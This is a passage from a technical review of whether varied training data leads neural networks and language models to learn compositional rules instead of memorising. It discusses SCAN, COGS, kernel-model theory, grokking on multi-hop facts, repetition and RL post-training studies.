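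Transformers trained to give only the final string scored 100% on their training data and 90–100% on new strings with familiar sequences of functions, but 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six. So they hadn't just memorised pairs of input and output strings. They seem to have learned each sequence as a separate unit, a partial rule that works for any string but not for new sequences.

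Accuracy stayed at zero even with longer sequences, which allow many more combinations, though longer sequences may also make the full rule harder to learn. Pruthi and colleagues used six functions throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger variety of functions would have helped.

Transformers trained to write out the string after each function got nearly all the new sequences right. The functions and the coverage were the same, so they probably did better because the rule was easier to learn. A network that gives only the final answer has to work out the intermediate string internally, without any direct training on it. In the image experiments, by contrast, both attributes are visible at once.

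Counting different sequences can also overstate how varied a training set is, because two sequences of functions such as sorting letters or keeping only vowels may do the same thing. For example, finding the most common letter and then sorting gives the same answer as sorting first. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did. These results counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched for at least 1% of inputs. When the threshold was 95%, accuracy on sequences with no equivalent in training was 84%, probably because many near-equivalents remained.

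The positions in which functions appear during training matter too, even for networks that write out each step. Accuracy fell as functions appeared more often at test time in positions where they had been rare in training. A network can see every function many times in training and still do poorly when a test starts with one that rarely came first.

### Different examples or covered pairs?

In *Diversity Drives, Coverage Follows*, a self-published paper, Henry (2026) found that choosing sentences to cover more pairs of words did not help on COGS, even though covering pairs was useful for the robot. Henry used T5-small, a language model with about 60 million weights and some general pretraining, and measured how many of the word–role pairs in the test appeared in training.

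Coverage made little difference once Henry accounted for other differences between the sets. In the first comparison, about 4,000 sentences chosen to cover many pairs gave 34.1% accuracy on the easier test, compared with 7.9% for 200 sentences repeated 20 times each. But these sets also differed in size, and when both contained 200 different sentences, the high-coverage set scored only 3.9%. Its sentences were also unusual, because the selection method favoured rare structures. Henry then compared randomly chosen sets with similar sentence lengths and depths but different coverage, and the difference was 0.37 points.

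Henry divides the original gap of 26.24 points into three parts: 30.20 from the number of different sentences, −4.33 from unusual sentences and 0.37 from coverage. The parts add up exactly because each is the difference between successive comparisons, so the exact sum adds no support beyond the individual comparisons. A companion post, also called *Diversity Drives, Coverage Follows* (2026), describes a further test with 1,000 and 2,000 sentences, in which high and low coverage again differed by less than half a point.

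Henry uses "diversity" to mean the number of different examples, which this report calls scale complexity. Larger random samples also contain more words and structures, so the result doesn't show that the number of examples matters in itself. This may be why the result seems to conflict with the control in Moisio and colleagues' experiment, where adding 60% more sentences didn't help. Their original COGS training set already had over 24,000 examples, and the added sentences had no new structures.

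The repetition results are harder to fit with Zhou and colleagues' second hypothesis, that frequent repetition encourages memorisation. Henry varied the number of passes over each sentence from 100 to 6,400. With 4,000 sentences, this changed average accuracy by less than one point. With 500 to 1,000 sentences, more repetition made a training run more likely to rise above near-zero accuracy. With 200 or fewer, no amount of repetition helped much. Repetition sometimes helped and did little harm, but the model's general pretraining may have made it less prone to memorise.

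Henry also trained a network with 12 million weights from scratch on four other benchmarks. A larger number of different examples improved accuracy on three of them. On the fourth, CFQ, where the task is to translate questions into database queries, the score stayed at about 10.6% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 20,000 examples. The network may have been too small for the task.

The COGS and robot results may differ because a missing pair was easier to infer from the others in COGS. A network that has seen many nouns as the subject of "see" has little need for examples with "cat", whereas the robot had only four options of each kind. The tests also compared different ranges of coverage. In Henry's most careful comparison with 200 sentences, coverage was 39% in one set and 54% in the other, while the robot's training sets ranged from 25% of pairs to all of them. *Diversity Drives, Coverage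 Follows* leaves open whether adding examples of rare pairs would help.

A training set can become more useful without resembling the test more closely. Keysers and others (2020) proposed compound divergence, which measures how much the mix of combinations differs between training and test, and found that accuracy fell as divergence rose. In Moisio and colleagues' versions of SCAN, however, accuracy rose with divergence. Adding invented verbs made the training data less like the fixed test on "jump", but provided more examples of words that behave as "jump" should.

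## When is memorising useful, and when do other shortcuts win?

Memorising is useful for anything no rule can predict, including the individual parts that a compositional rule combines. A network can also learn a wrong rule, like the partial one for "jump", or a mixture of rule and memory. More varied data removes these shortcuts only if it includes cases where they fail. Most of the evidence comes from simple mathematical models and small networks.

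### Things that a network has to store

A model has to memorise the capital of France even if it knows a hundred other capitals, because no rule gives the answer. The same goes for people's names, and for idioms such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning doesn't follow from "kick" and "bucket". Irregular verbs also have to be memorised, since the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" doesn't turn "go" into "went".

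Variety of this kind makes every solution longer. In the earlier example with 80 verbs, the lookup table took 57,600 bits and the rule took 1,680. Suppose the training data also contains 1,000 unrelated facts, each with a 36-bit answer. Both solutions must store these facts, which brings the totals to 93,600 and 37,680 bits. The table goes from 34 times as long as the rule to only 2.5 times as long.

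A defender of the bit-count argument can reply that the difference is still 55,920 bits, so the network should use the rule for the commands and store only the facts. This assumes that one network can do both without one interfering with the other.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied this assumption mathematically. In their model, each input x is a list of random numbers, and each label is +1 or −1:

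- With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a rule. It is the sign of w·x, a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with the same hidden weights w every time.
- With probability ε, the label is random. These examples are the facts.

The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and give the right labels for the facts it has seen. The data looks the same as data with labelling errors, but here remembering the random labels is part of the task.

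Applying the rule perfectly gives the right label for only half of the facts, since a random label agrees with the rule half the time. A linear model, which has one weight for each number in the input, can't both learn the rule and memorise the facts well.

Wider models can. Farné and colleagues analysed kernel models, which predict a label by comparing the new input with every training input. In a simple version, the influence of a training input with similarity ρ is proportional to

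K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

The similarity ρ is 1 for identical inputs. For two unrelated inputs of 10,000 numbers each, it is typically about 0.01 in size, so ρ² is about 0.0001. The second term therefore matters mainly when the model sees a training input again, so it can store facts with little effect on the answers to new inputs. The model learns the rule through the first term, which adds up weak similarities over thousands of examples.

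For models trained on squared error, the best balance between the two terms is

b/a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This value of b is 0.57 with no facts, 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts and 5.3 when half are. A model with this balance remembers every fact and applies the rule as well as any model of its type can. If b is smaller, the model needs a penalty on large weights to apply the rule equally well, and the penalty makes it forget some facts. A model with a larger b remembers all the facts but applies the rule less well.

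A model can remember facts and lose very little accuracy on new inputs. With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per input number, a model with the best balance gets 20.8% of new inputs wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner of the rule, which doesn't have to remember any facts.

With much more data, memorising facts may interfere more with learning the rule. A linear model trained with another common loss function can halve its error by doubling its data when there are no facts to memorise. When there are facts, the researchers' calculations suggest that both linear and kernel models need about four times the data to halve their error. The researchers don't know whether any network can learn the rule at the faster rate while also remembering the facts.

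They also used photographs, labelling cats +1, dogs −1 and 1,228 cars at random. They trained convolutional networks without weight decay, then retrained only the last layer with different penalties on its weights. When the earlier layers had random weights, the last layer that did best on new cats and dogs got many of the cars' random labels wrong. When the earlier layers came from a trained four-layer network, the best last layer still got every car's label right.

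Learned features can therefore make it easier to combine a rule with exceptions. But cars are probably easier to tell apart from cats and dogs than idioms are from ordinary sentences, because cars look quite different, while idioms use the same words. Neither version of the task requires combining parts.

### Learning the rule can disturb the exceptions

Even if a network eventually learns both the rule and the exceptions, they can conflict during training. Children learning English may say "went", switch to "goed" for a while, and later return to "went". *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) found a similar pattern in small networks trained to fit a sine wave with one stretch raised by 0.8.

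When about 15% of the training points came from this stretch, the networks first learned to raise it by about 0.65, then fell back to 0.43 while their fit to the rest of the curve improved, and later approached 0.8. The setback was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5% of the data, and almost disappeared at 40%. One of the four curves Sabatelli tried produced no real setback, so rarity isn't the only cause.

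Adding varied examples of the rule makes each exception rarer, which could make such setbacks worse. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports a related effect in language models, where more complex statistical patterns in the training data could slow the learning of facts even when other factors stayed the same.

### Adding up pictures the network has seen once

A rule can also combine memorised facts. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add the values of three pictures. Most pictures were handwritten digits. The researchers also used ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and gave each a value from 0 to 9. Each of these ten characters appeared in only one of about 32,000 training examples.

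One example can be enough to learn the value of a new character. Suppose a network already knows the digits and sees a 3, a 5 and an unfamiliar character that add up to 15. The character must be worth 7. If another example shows that a second character is worth 4, the network can work out that the two characters and a 2 add up to 13, although the three never appeared together in training.

This works only if the rare characters appear with familiar pictures. If the two characters had appeared only together, the network could have learned that they add up to 11, but not the value of each. Zhou, Ma and Ge proved more generally that linear models can learn most features that appear only once, and use them in new combinations, if few training examples contain more than one rare feature.

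In their test, each example contained two of the ten rare characters:

| How the network combines the pictures | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one number per picture | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| One trained layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two trained layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the pictures from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, the first three networks memorised the rare characters and could use them in new sums. Strong weight decay raised their training loss only slightly, to 0.05 at most, but made their test loss roughly 5 to 16 times as high.

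This is probably because each rare character has so little effect on the training loss. If the loss is the squared error, being wrong by 5 on one of 32,000 examples raises the average by only 25/32,000, or about 0.0008. Keeping the weights small can reduce the weight penalty by more than that.

In modular addition, by contrast, weight decay favoured the rule. The cost argument can explain the difference by what the networks had to store. Weight decay worked against storing whole examples in modular addition, but here it worked against storing the values of single characters, which the rule needs just as SCAN's rule needs a dictionary entry for "jump". This explanation seems right, but it means that a pressure against memorising can also remove parts of the rule, especially the rare ones.

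Memorising the parts isn't enough by itself. The network in the last row also fitted its training data but couldn't use the rare characters in new sums. The other three networks processed each picture separately by design, and the first had addition built in. The experiment therefore shows that memorising parts and composing them can work together, much as the image generators in the parity experiments recombined memorised groups, but it doesn't show that memorising leads a network to discover how to compose.

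### When repeating examples helps

According to Zhou, Jiang and Bansal's second hypothesis, repetition should hurt, as it did on GeoQuery. Charton and Kempe found that it could help. Besides modular multiplication, they tested Transformers on two other tasks, one of which was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. After about a billion training presentations, networks that had seen 25 million different examples about 42 times each could identify 62 of the divisors from 1 to 100, compared with 27 for networks that had seen almost every example only once.

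Charton and Kempe then combined repeated and new examples. A quarter of the presentations came from a random set of 50,000 examples, each repeated about 3,000 times, and the rest were new. After 600 million presentations, these networks could identify 67 divisors, compared with 25 for networks trained only on new examples.

Repeating carefully chosen examples was, at best, slightly better than repeating random ones. Replacing the repeated set after every 10 to 100 repetitions made no difference, so the benefit of repetition probably doesn't depend on a lasting memory of particular examples.

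Liu and colleagues' explanation for parity, that the layers grow unevenly, may apply here too. In a two-layer network, the updates to the first layer are proportional to the weights in the second, which start out small. The first layer therefore learns useful features sooner if chance imbalances in the data make the second layer grow early.

A defender of the cost argument can therefore reply that repetition helped by compensating for badly scaled layers, since rescaling those layers directly sometimes removed the advantage. Too much repetition also led to overfitting. On the divisor task, networks trained on only a million different examples never learned more than about 21 divisors.

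Liu and colleagues don't expect to see the benefit directly in much ordinary text, but think it could matter for structured tasks such as formal reasoning. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) report a possible example in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on detailed solutions written by other models, with 51,200 updates in each run. One pass over 51,200 solutions gave an average accuracy of 17% on three tests of mathematics and science, while 32 passes over 1,600 solutions gave 39%.

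The gains levelled off when the model could predict almost every word of its training data. Part of the improvement came from learning to finish answers, as models completed only 24% of them after one training pass but about 89% after 32. Further repetition could also make results worse. A model with 4 billion weights reached 29% after eight passes but only 12% after 128. The model had probably learned most of the necessary skills before fine-tuning, so the gains are weak evidence that repetition helps a network find a new rule.

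Chudnovsky and colleagues found that, in training on ordinary text, the harm peaked at about 1,400 repeats for their smallest model, roughly nine times as many as for their largest. This may be because larger models need fewer repeats to memorise a document.

These results could be reconciled if repetition helps a network start learning but later takes time away from new material. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when a few individuals appeared much more often than others in the training data, the early period without progress was generally shorter, but the model then acquired knowledge more slowly.

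### Models that can only add up values

Even very simple models can learn something other than the rule or a full lookup table. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) studies kernel models whose internal features are fixed, so training changes only the last layer. Each input consists of components, such as a colour and a shape, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share.

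They proved that these models can only add up values. A model has a value for each component and for each combination of components that appeared in training. With two components per input, the output is:

- for a familiar pair: value of the first + value of the second + value of the pair
- for a new pair: value of the first + value of the second

The pair values let the model fit any training data, but they don't help with new pairs. The model can therefore generalise only when adding separate values gives the right answer.

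This fails when the task is to decide whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and B belong to one group, D and E belong to another, and a positive output means "same group". The new pairs A–B and D–E then need positive outputs, while A–E and D–B need negative ones. But the outputs for A–B and D–E have the same total as those for A–E and D–B, because both totals add up the values of the same four items. That total would have to be both positive and negative, so more examples of other pairs can't solve the problem.

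### Memorisation leak

Kernel models can also make mistakes on tasks they are able to solve. Lippl and Stachenfeld call it a memorisation leak when a model partly memorises its training examples even though it has found the right rule.

Suppose each symbol has a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the task is to add two of them. Training covers only pairs in which at least one symbol is worth 0. The model learns, for example, that a symbol worth 3 and a symbol worth 0 make 3. It would assign the 3 to the first symbol if it followed the rule, but to the pair if it memorised the example.

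These models find the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the features for a single symbol have a strength of 0.4 and those for a pair have a strength of 0.2. Producing an output of c then costs c²/0.4 through the symbol and c²/0.2 through the pair:

| Solution | Assigned to the symbol | Assigned to the pair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 3 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Memorising | 0 | 3 | 45 |
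| Mixture | 2 | 1 | 15 |

The rule carries half the penalty of memorising, but the mixture carries a smaller penalty than either. The model therefore learns only two-thirds of each symbol's value. For the new pair of 3 and 1, it adds 2 and 0.67 to get 2.67 instead of 4.

Training each symbol with more partners reduces the leak, because the model can reuse the symbol's value in every pair but needs a separate value for each pair. With these strengths, the formula that Lippl and Stachenfeld derived becomes

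share of the correct answer = 0.4p / (0.4p + 0.2)

where p is the number of symbols that appear in training with every other symbol. The share is 67% for p = 1, 80% for p = 2 and 89% for p = 4.

The rule does better as the number of combinations grows, which fits the cost argument, but the formula doesn't include the total number of symbols. A hundred new symbols that each appeared only with 0 would leave the share at 67%, as long as their values still averaged zero. In these models, variety helps only when it gives each part more partners. Networks that learn their own features may be different, since adding verbs to SCAN did help with "jump".

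The leak also occurred in ordinary networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers to add the values of two pictures. The networks' answers for new pairs were too close to zero, and the error generally shrank when training included more partners. Moving the two digits further apart also helped the convolutional networks, probably because it made their features less specific to particular pairs.

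### Shortcut bias

A model can also rely on a clue that works for much of the training data but fails on new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this shortcut bias. In their example, each input has a context (1 or 2) and two features. Each feature has six possible values, three in category X and three in category Y. The answer is the category of the first feature in context 1 and of the second feature in context 2.

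This gives 72 possible inputs. The hardest version of the task excludes from training all 18 inputs where the first feature is in Y and the second is in X. A shortcut that always answers X in context 1 and Y in context 2 is right for 36 of the remaining 54 inputs, but wrong for all 18 excluded ones. Models that failed relied on this shortcut and memorised most of the training inputs it got wrong.

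Another wrong rule fits the training data even better. It counts context 1 as a vote for X, context 2 as a vote for Y and each feature as a vote for its own category, then chooses the majority. This gives the right answer for all 54 training inputs and the wrong answer for all 18 missing ones.

How well the two wrong rules fit depends on how many of the nine missing pairs of feature values stay out of training:

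| Pairs left out | Training inputs | Context alone is right | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 54 | 36 (67%) | 54 (100%) |
| 4 | 64 | 36 (56%) | 54 (84%) |
| 1 | 70 | 36 (51%) | 54 (77%) |

Lippl and Stachenfeld trained the three kinds of image network on this task. On new combinations, all three did worse than chance in the hardest version and better than chance in the two easier ones. In the kernel models, success on the hardest version depended on details such as the number of layers and the activation function. This dependence isn't surprising, since the training data alone doesn't rule out the majority vote.

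More variety elsewhere wouldn't rule out the majority vote either. With 30 values per category instead of three, the hardest version would have 5,400 training inputs, and the majority vote would still fit them all. Adding ten of the 18 missing inputs to the original training set would work better, because the majority vote gets all ten wrong.

The burden of memorising special cases can explain why the context shortcut becomes less attractive. As training covers more of the missing pairs, a model using this shortcut has to memorise 18, then 28, then 34 special cases. But the majority vote has no special cases to memorise when all nine pairs are missing, so this explanation has the same problem with the majority vote as with the partial rule for "jump".

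## Does the argument hold for pretrained language models?

The argument probably holds in part for pretrained language models, though the evidence is much weaker than for small networks. Varied data still seems to matter, especially when it shows facts or skills in more combinations. But most studies of larger models change the variety of the data together with its amount, difficulty or source, so they can't show which of these made the difference.

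### More place names for T5

Zhou and colleagues repeated some of their GeoQuery experiments with T5-base, a language model with about 220 million weights and general pretraining on text. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on the original questions and on the set with 20 times as many examples, and averaged three runs:

| Training data | Order | Query split (%) | Question split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
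| Original | Ordinary | 67.7 | 80.1 |
| 20 times | Ordinary | 72.0 | 79.7 |
| 20 times | Repeated examples | 65.4 | 81.7 |
| 20 times | Repeated names | 51.1 | 61.7 |

Training with more invented place names gave no consistent gain. The paper attributes this to the "jump-start" that pretraining gives the model. A model trained on a lot of text already treats Texas and California as the same kind of thing, so it doesn't need many invented place names to learn this.

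The explanation is plausible, but the query split is too noisy to test it. The standard error of the 4.3-point rise is about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain like the 5.5 points that networks trained from scratch gained. The question split is more informative. On that split, the networks trained from scratch gained 3.7 points, while T5 lost 0.4 (standard error about 1.1).

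Starting with only a few of the names hurt T5 about as much as it hurt the smaller networks. Accuracy was 21 points lower than with the ordinary order on one split and 18 points lower on the other, which left T5 less accurate than with the original data. Pretraining therefore didn't protect the model from narrow fine-tuning data. As before, part of the drop may come from the learning rate, which had already fallen a long way by the time the last names appeared.

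The largest difference is between T5 and the networks trained from scratch, which scored only 42.4% on the query split with the original data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because the pretraining text is varied and seldom repeats itself. This comparison can't test that idea, because T5 is also far larger and was trained on far more text.

### Combining two stored facts

To name the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born, a model has to combine the facts that she was born in Poland and that Poland's capital is Warsaw. Language models can recall each fact separately and still get the combined question wrong when they have to answer without first writing out the country.

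Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this with invented facts so that they could control every combination in training. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style Transformer from scratch. The main setting had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and all 40,000 of these basic facts appeared in training. The training data also included inferred facts, each combining two basic facts, but 5% of the basic facts were reserved and never used in these combinations.

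With 7.2 inferred facts for every basic fact outside the reserved set, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. Its accuracy on them approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, which is another case of grokking.

The ratio of inferred to basic facts strongly affected how soon this happened. At a ratio of 18, the network got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data. When the researchers held the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities instead, the delay, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. They concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than its size.

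They explain this with circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a rough measure of cost. A network that memorises has to store every basic and inferred fact. A network that follows the rule looks up one fact in its lower layers and the next in its upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of each basic fact. For their data, this gives:

| Entities | Ratio | Facts stored when memorising | Facts stored with the rule, at most |
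|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9 | 382,000 | 78,000 |
| 4,000 | 9 | 764,000 | 156,000 |
| 2,000 | 18 | 724,000 | 78,000 |

If the number of combinations per entity stays the same, doubling the entities doubles the storage needed for both memorising and the rule, so memorising still takes 4.9 times as much. Doubling the number of combinations per entity raises this to 9.3 times. More data therefore favours the rule only if the number of combinations grows faster than the number of parts. This fits the results on modular addition, where the researchers added pairs while keeping the same 113 numbers, which also raised the number of combinations per part.

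The ratio is tied to coverage, though. Each basic fact leads to an entity with about 19 usable facts of its own, so the ratio can't go above about 19. Training covers about 47% of the possible combinations at a ratio of 9 and about 95% at a ratio of 18. The experiment shows that size matters little when coverage stays the same, but it can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of storage.

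### Facts that never appeared in a combination

The network never learned to combine the reserved facts with each other. Its accuracy on questions that required this was still zero after two million training steps, although it had learned every fact involved.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation and found that the network got the first step right even for reserved facts. It failed on the second step because its upper layers held copies only of facts that had appeared as a second step in training. If the capital of Poland never appeared that way, the network can't look it up in the upper layers, even if the lower layers store it.

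The argument predicts the failure in this case. Copying the 2,000 reserved facts into the upper layers would take extra storage without lowering the training loss. The network has again learned a partial rule, but this one takes less storage than the full rule, whereas the partial and full rules for "jump" took about the same amount.

A different task supports this account. When the network had to compare two people's ages, it did learn to use reserved facts. It could look up both ages in parallel in the same layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. Making different layers share their weights also improved performance on the two-step task.

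But shared weights don't solve the problem completely. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer of this kind until it could combine the reserved facts, then taught it 2,000 new ones. It could use a new fact as the first step almost immediately. When it needed a new fact as the second step, it usually found the right intermediate entity but couldn't get from there to the answer.

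In another experiment, researchers added training questions that paired each reserved fact with ordinary facts, in both positions. The network then learned to combine reserved facts within 300,000 training steps, instead of about a million. When the added questions used reserved facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose, but the network no longer worked out the entity connecting the two facts. It also couldn't combine new facts with old ones later. High accuracy on new combinations therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the intended rule.

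Writing out the intermediate answer may avoid part of the problem, because the network can then start each lookup from its first layer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained a one-layer Transformer to follow chains of relations and output every entity along the way. All the facts appeared on their own, but some never appeared in a chain. Training on a mixture of single facts and chains gave better results on chains with these facts than training on either alone. In a similar task in ordinary language, the best score fell as the researchers kept more facts out of the chains.

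### Adding synthetic facts to real data

Real data often has far fewer combinations than these artificial sets. 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions based on Wikipedia, has only about one inferred fact for every two basic ones. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used a language model to generate more facts of both kinds.

For questions that compare two places, the researchers expanded the data from 120 basic and 60 inferred facts to 1,000 and 8,000, or 8 inferred facts per basic fact. For questions that chain facts together, they expanded it from 200 and 100 to 800 and 5,000, a ratio of 6.25. They then trained a GPT-2-sized Transformer from scratch and reported the best of three runs.

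On questions whose facts had never appeared in a combination, accuracy rose from 59% to 96% for comparisons but only from 3% to 7% for chains. The network got 93% of chained questions right when their facts had appeared in other combinations. Wang and colleagues found the same difference between comparisons and chains when they used invented facts.

Abramov and colleagues attribute the gain to the higher ratio. Their experiment can't establish this, because the number of places, the number of questions and the ratio all rose together. The comparison questions were also narrow, mostly about whether two places are in the same country.

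### Three and four steps

Longer chains need much more data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" In the larger version there were 500 people with 20 relations each. The models had to give the final name at once. The table shows the smallest training sets tested that gave over 80% accuracy on new questions:

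| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each additional step in a question required ten times as many training questions, although these made up a smaller share of all possible questions. With half the required number, accuracy on three-step and four-step questions was below 7%. The researchers kept the number of training steps the same for each task, so the larger training sets also repeated each question less often.

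The amount of storage needed doesn't explain these thresholds well. There are only 10,000 basic facts, so even four copies of each would make 40,000 entries. Memorising a million four-step questions takes about 25 times as much storage, yet the models still didn't learn the rule from them. That is also 100 questions per basic fact, far above the ratio of 18 at which Wang and colleagues' network generalised almost at once. The models probably had trouble finding the rule, as the image generators did with parity in large groups. Longer training might have helped, since these runs lasted 40,000 training steps and grokking can take far longer.

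In the first of two further experiments that support this reading, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps of a four-step chain. The models learned this task from 20,000 questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the amount of data needed depends more on the number of relation combinations than on the number of facts in a chain. Fixing the relations also leaves only 40,000 possible questions, so the same 20,000 cover half of them instead of about 0.1%. Here, adding variety to the task made the rule harder to learn.

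In the second, the researchers added two-step and three-step questions to the four-step training data. The models still needed two million four-step questions when all the questions were mixed from the start, but 100,000 were enough when the models trained on the easier questions first. The extra questions were the same in both cases, so the order must have made the rule easier to find.

Pretraining on text didn't remove the need for data. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on the same questions, it again needed ten times as many for three steps and 100 times as many for four. This result comes from one run of a model that is very small by current standards, but it suggests that general pretraining doesn't automatically give a model a rule for chaining facts without writing out the steps.

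### Practising skills together

Studies of larger models mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The models usually write out their reasoning, so these results concern a different skill from combining facts internally.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared practice on single skills with practice on combinations. Their tasks involved data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-skill task might involve inserting one number into a list, and a combined task inserting a number, deleting another and inserting a third. They trained models with 4, 7 and 8 billion weights, using the same number of training steps for both kinds of practice.

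Training on single skills improved those skills but helped little with combinations, especially when a task required switching between insertion and deletion. Training on combinations improved performance on them and usually on single skills too. This is good evidence that learning individual skills isn't enough for combining them, even for a pretrained model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of variety, because a combined task also trains several operations at once and requires the model to keep track of the results.

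*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which combinations a model needs to practise. The model had to apply several functions in a row to a string of letters. Training used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, then reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning left out a function, practising that function alone didn't repair the gap, but practising combinations that used it did. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' network failed on facts that had never been a second step in training.

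The best results came when the worked solutions covered every function and reinforcement learning focused on combinations the solutions left out. Kong and colleagues argue that worked solutions always show certain steps together, so a model can copy them without learning that the steps are separate. Reinforcement learning produces more varied attempts, and the reward then favours the steps that matter. If so, some of the useful variety comes from the model's own attempts rather than the training set.

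Practice on short combinations can also help with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy after this training, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. But the joined problems are longer and harder than the originals, so the gain may come from practice at using one answer to solve the next problem.

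Models don't always transfer equally well to all new structures. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models could build expressions with shapes not seen in training, but they still struggled with some lopsided shapes, even ones with no more levels than shapes they could handle.

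### Variety, difficulty or training method?

A varied training set often contains easier examples, and these may help for a different reason. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) tested this by comparing two training sets with the same number of difficulty levels. In one experiment, the first set had problems of difficulty 10, 13, 17 and 20, and the second had 17, 18, 19 and 20. Both sets had the same share of problems at level 20, and the amount of training was the same.

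The set with easier problems gave much better accuracy at level 20. The number of levels therefore can't explain the gain, although that set also covered a wider range. The result agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that short SCAN* commands made a new verb easier to learn, and with Yao's finding that models benefited from starting with short chains.

The quality of the examples can also differ. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) reports that 4,000 examples with varied combinations of skills improved models on a test of combined skills, while 52,000 simple ones made them worse. One model with 7 billion weights fell from 45.4 to −11.4 on a scale that allows negative scores. Adding examples therefore doesn't always help, but the two sets came from different sources. Poor answers in the larger set could have caused a drop this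 large, however varied its instructions were.

The training method is another possible explanation. Fu and Liu found that supervised fine-tuning made models rely too much on combinations that were frequent in training, and that reinforcement learning gave better results on new ones. He, Li and colleagues found that models given supervised training on worked solutions did well on problems of familiar length, but on longer problems they did much worse than models trained with reinforcement learning. Two models can therefore differ on new combinations even if their training data is equally varied.

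### Changing the pretraining data

The most direct way to test the argument would be to vary the pretraining data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) compared models pretrained on different collections of reasoning examples. Models pretrained on a large, diverse collection scored an average of 9.09 percentage points higher than those pretrained on a smaller, less diverse one, with the largest gains in mathematics, science and code. Adding the smaller collection to the larger one brought little further benefit on reasoning tasks.

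The comparison favours diverse data, but size and diversity changed together. The tests were also general benchmarks, which don't show whether a particular combination of skills was missing from training, so a model could score higher because it had seen more of the kinds of problem in the test.

Huang and colleagues varied the number of different examples without changing the amount of training. They pretrained a model with 150 million weights on a mixture of general mathematical web text and worked solutions, using 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available solutions. They kept the total number of words from solutions the same, so each solution in the smallest pool appeared four times as often as it did in the full one.

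With a larger pool, the best mixture contained more general web text and fewer worked solutions. Zhou and colleagues' second hypothesis would suggest the opposite, since the model sees each solution less often when the pool is larger, so extra practice on solutions should be more useful. Huang and colleagues consider the result consistent with their theory, in which the best share of single facts rises as the reasoning examples cover more of the facts. They compared only three mixtures, with 10%, 20% or 30% worked solutions.

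Heavy repetition did seem to do harm in the most extreme case. A model trained only on the solutions, for about 36 passes, reached a training loss of 0.2, but its loss on a separate test of school mathematics was 7.5, compared with 1.6 for the best mixture. That looks like memorisation, although the lack of general text in its training may also have contributed. None of these pretraining runs tested combinations deliberately held out of the data.

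### What the success of current models can show

The strongest models of late 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. It is hard to see how a model could do this by looking up stored answers. These models clearly combine familiar parts in new ways, at least when they can write out their reasoning.

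The success of pretrained language models on compositional tasks can't show that diverse training data caused this ability. Compared with the small networks that failed on SCAN, these models have far more weights, train on far more text, go through several kinds of training and can work through a problem in steps. Any of these differences could help, and some could have opposite effects. For example, extra width made networks memorise more in the urn experiments, but larger networks did better on new combinations of modules.

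It is also hard to know which combinations are new to a pretrained language model. If the training data contains a problem very similar to the test problem, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the model learned the rule. A proof of an open problem avoids this difficulty, because the finished proof could not have been in the training data, but we still can't tell from it which property of the data made the proof possible.

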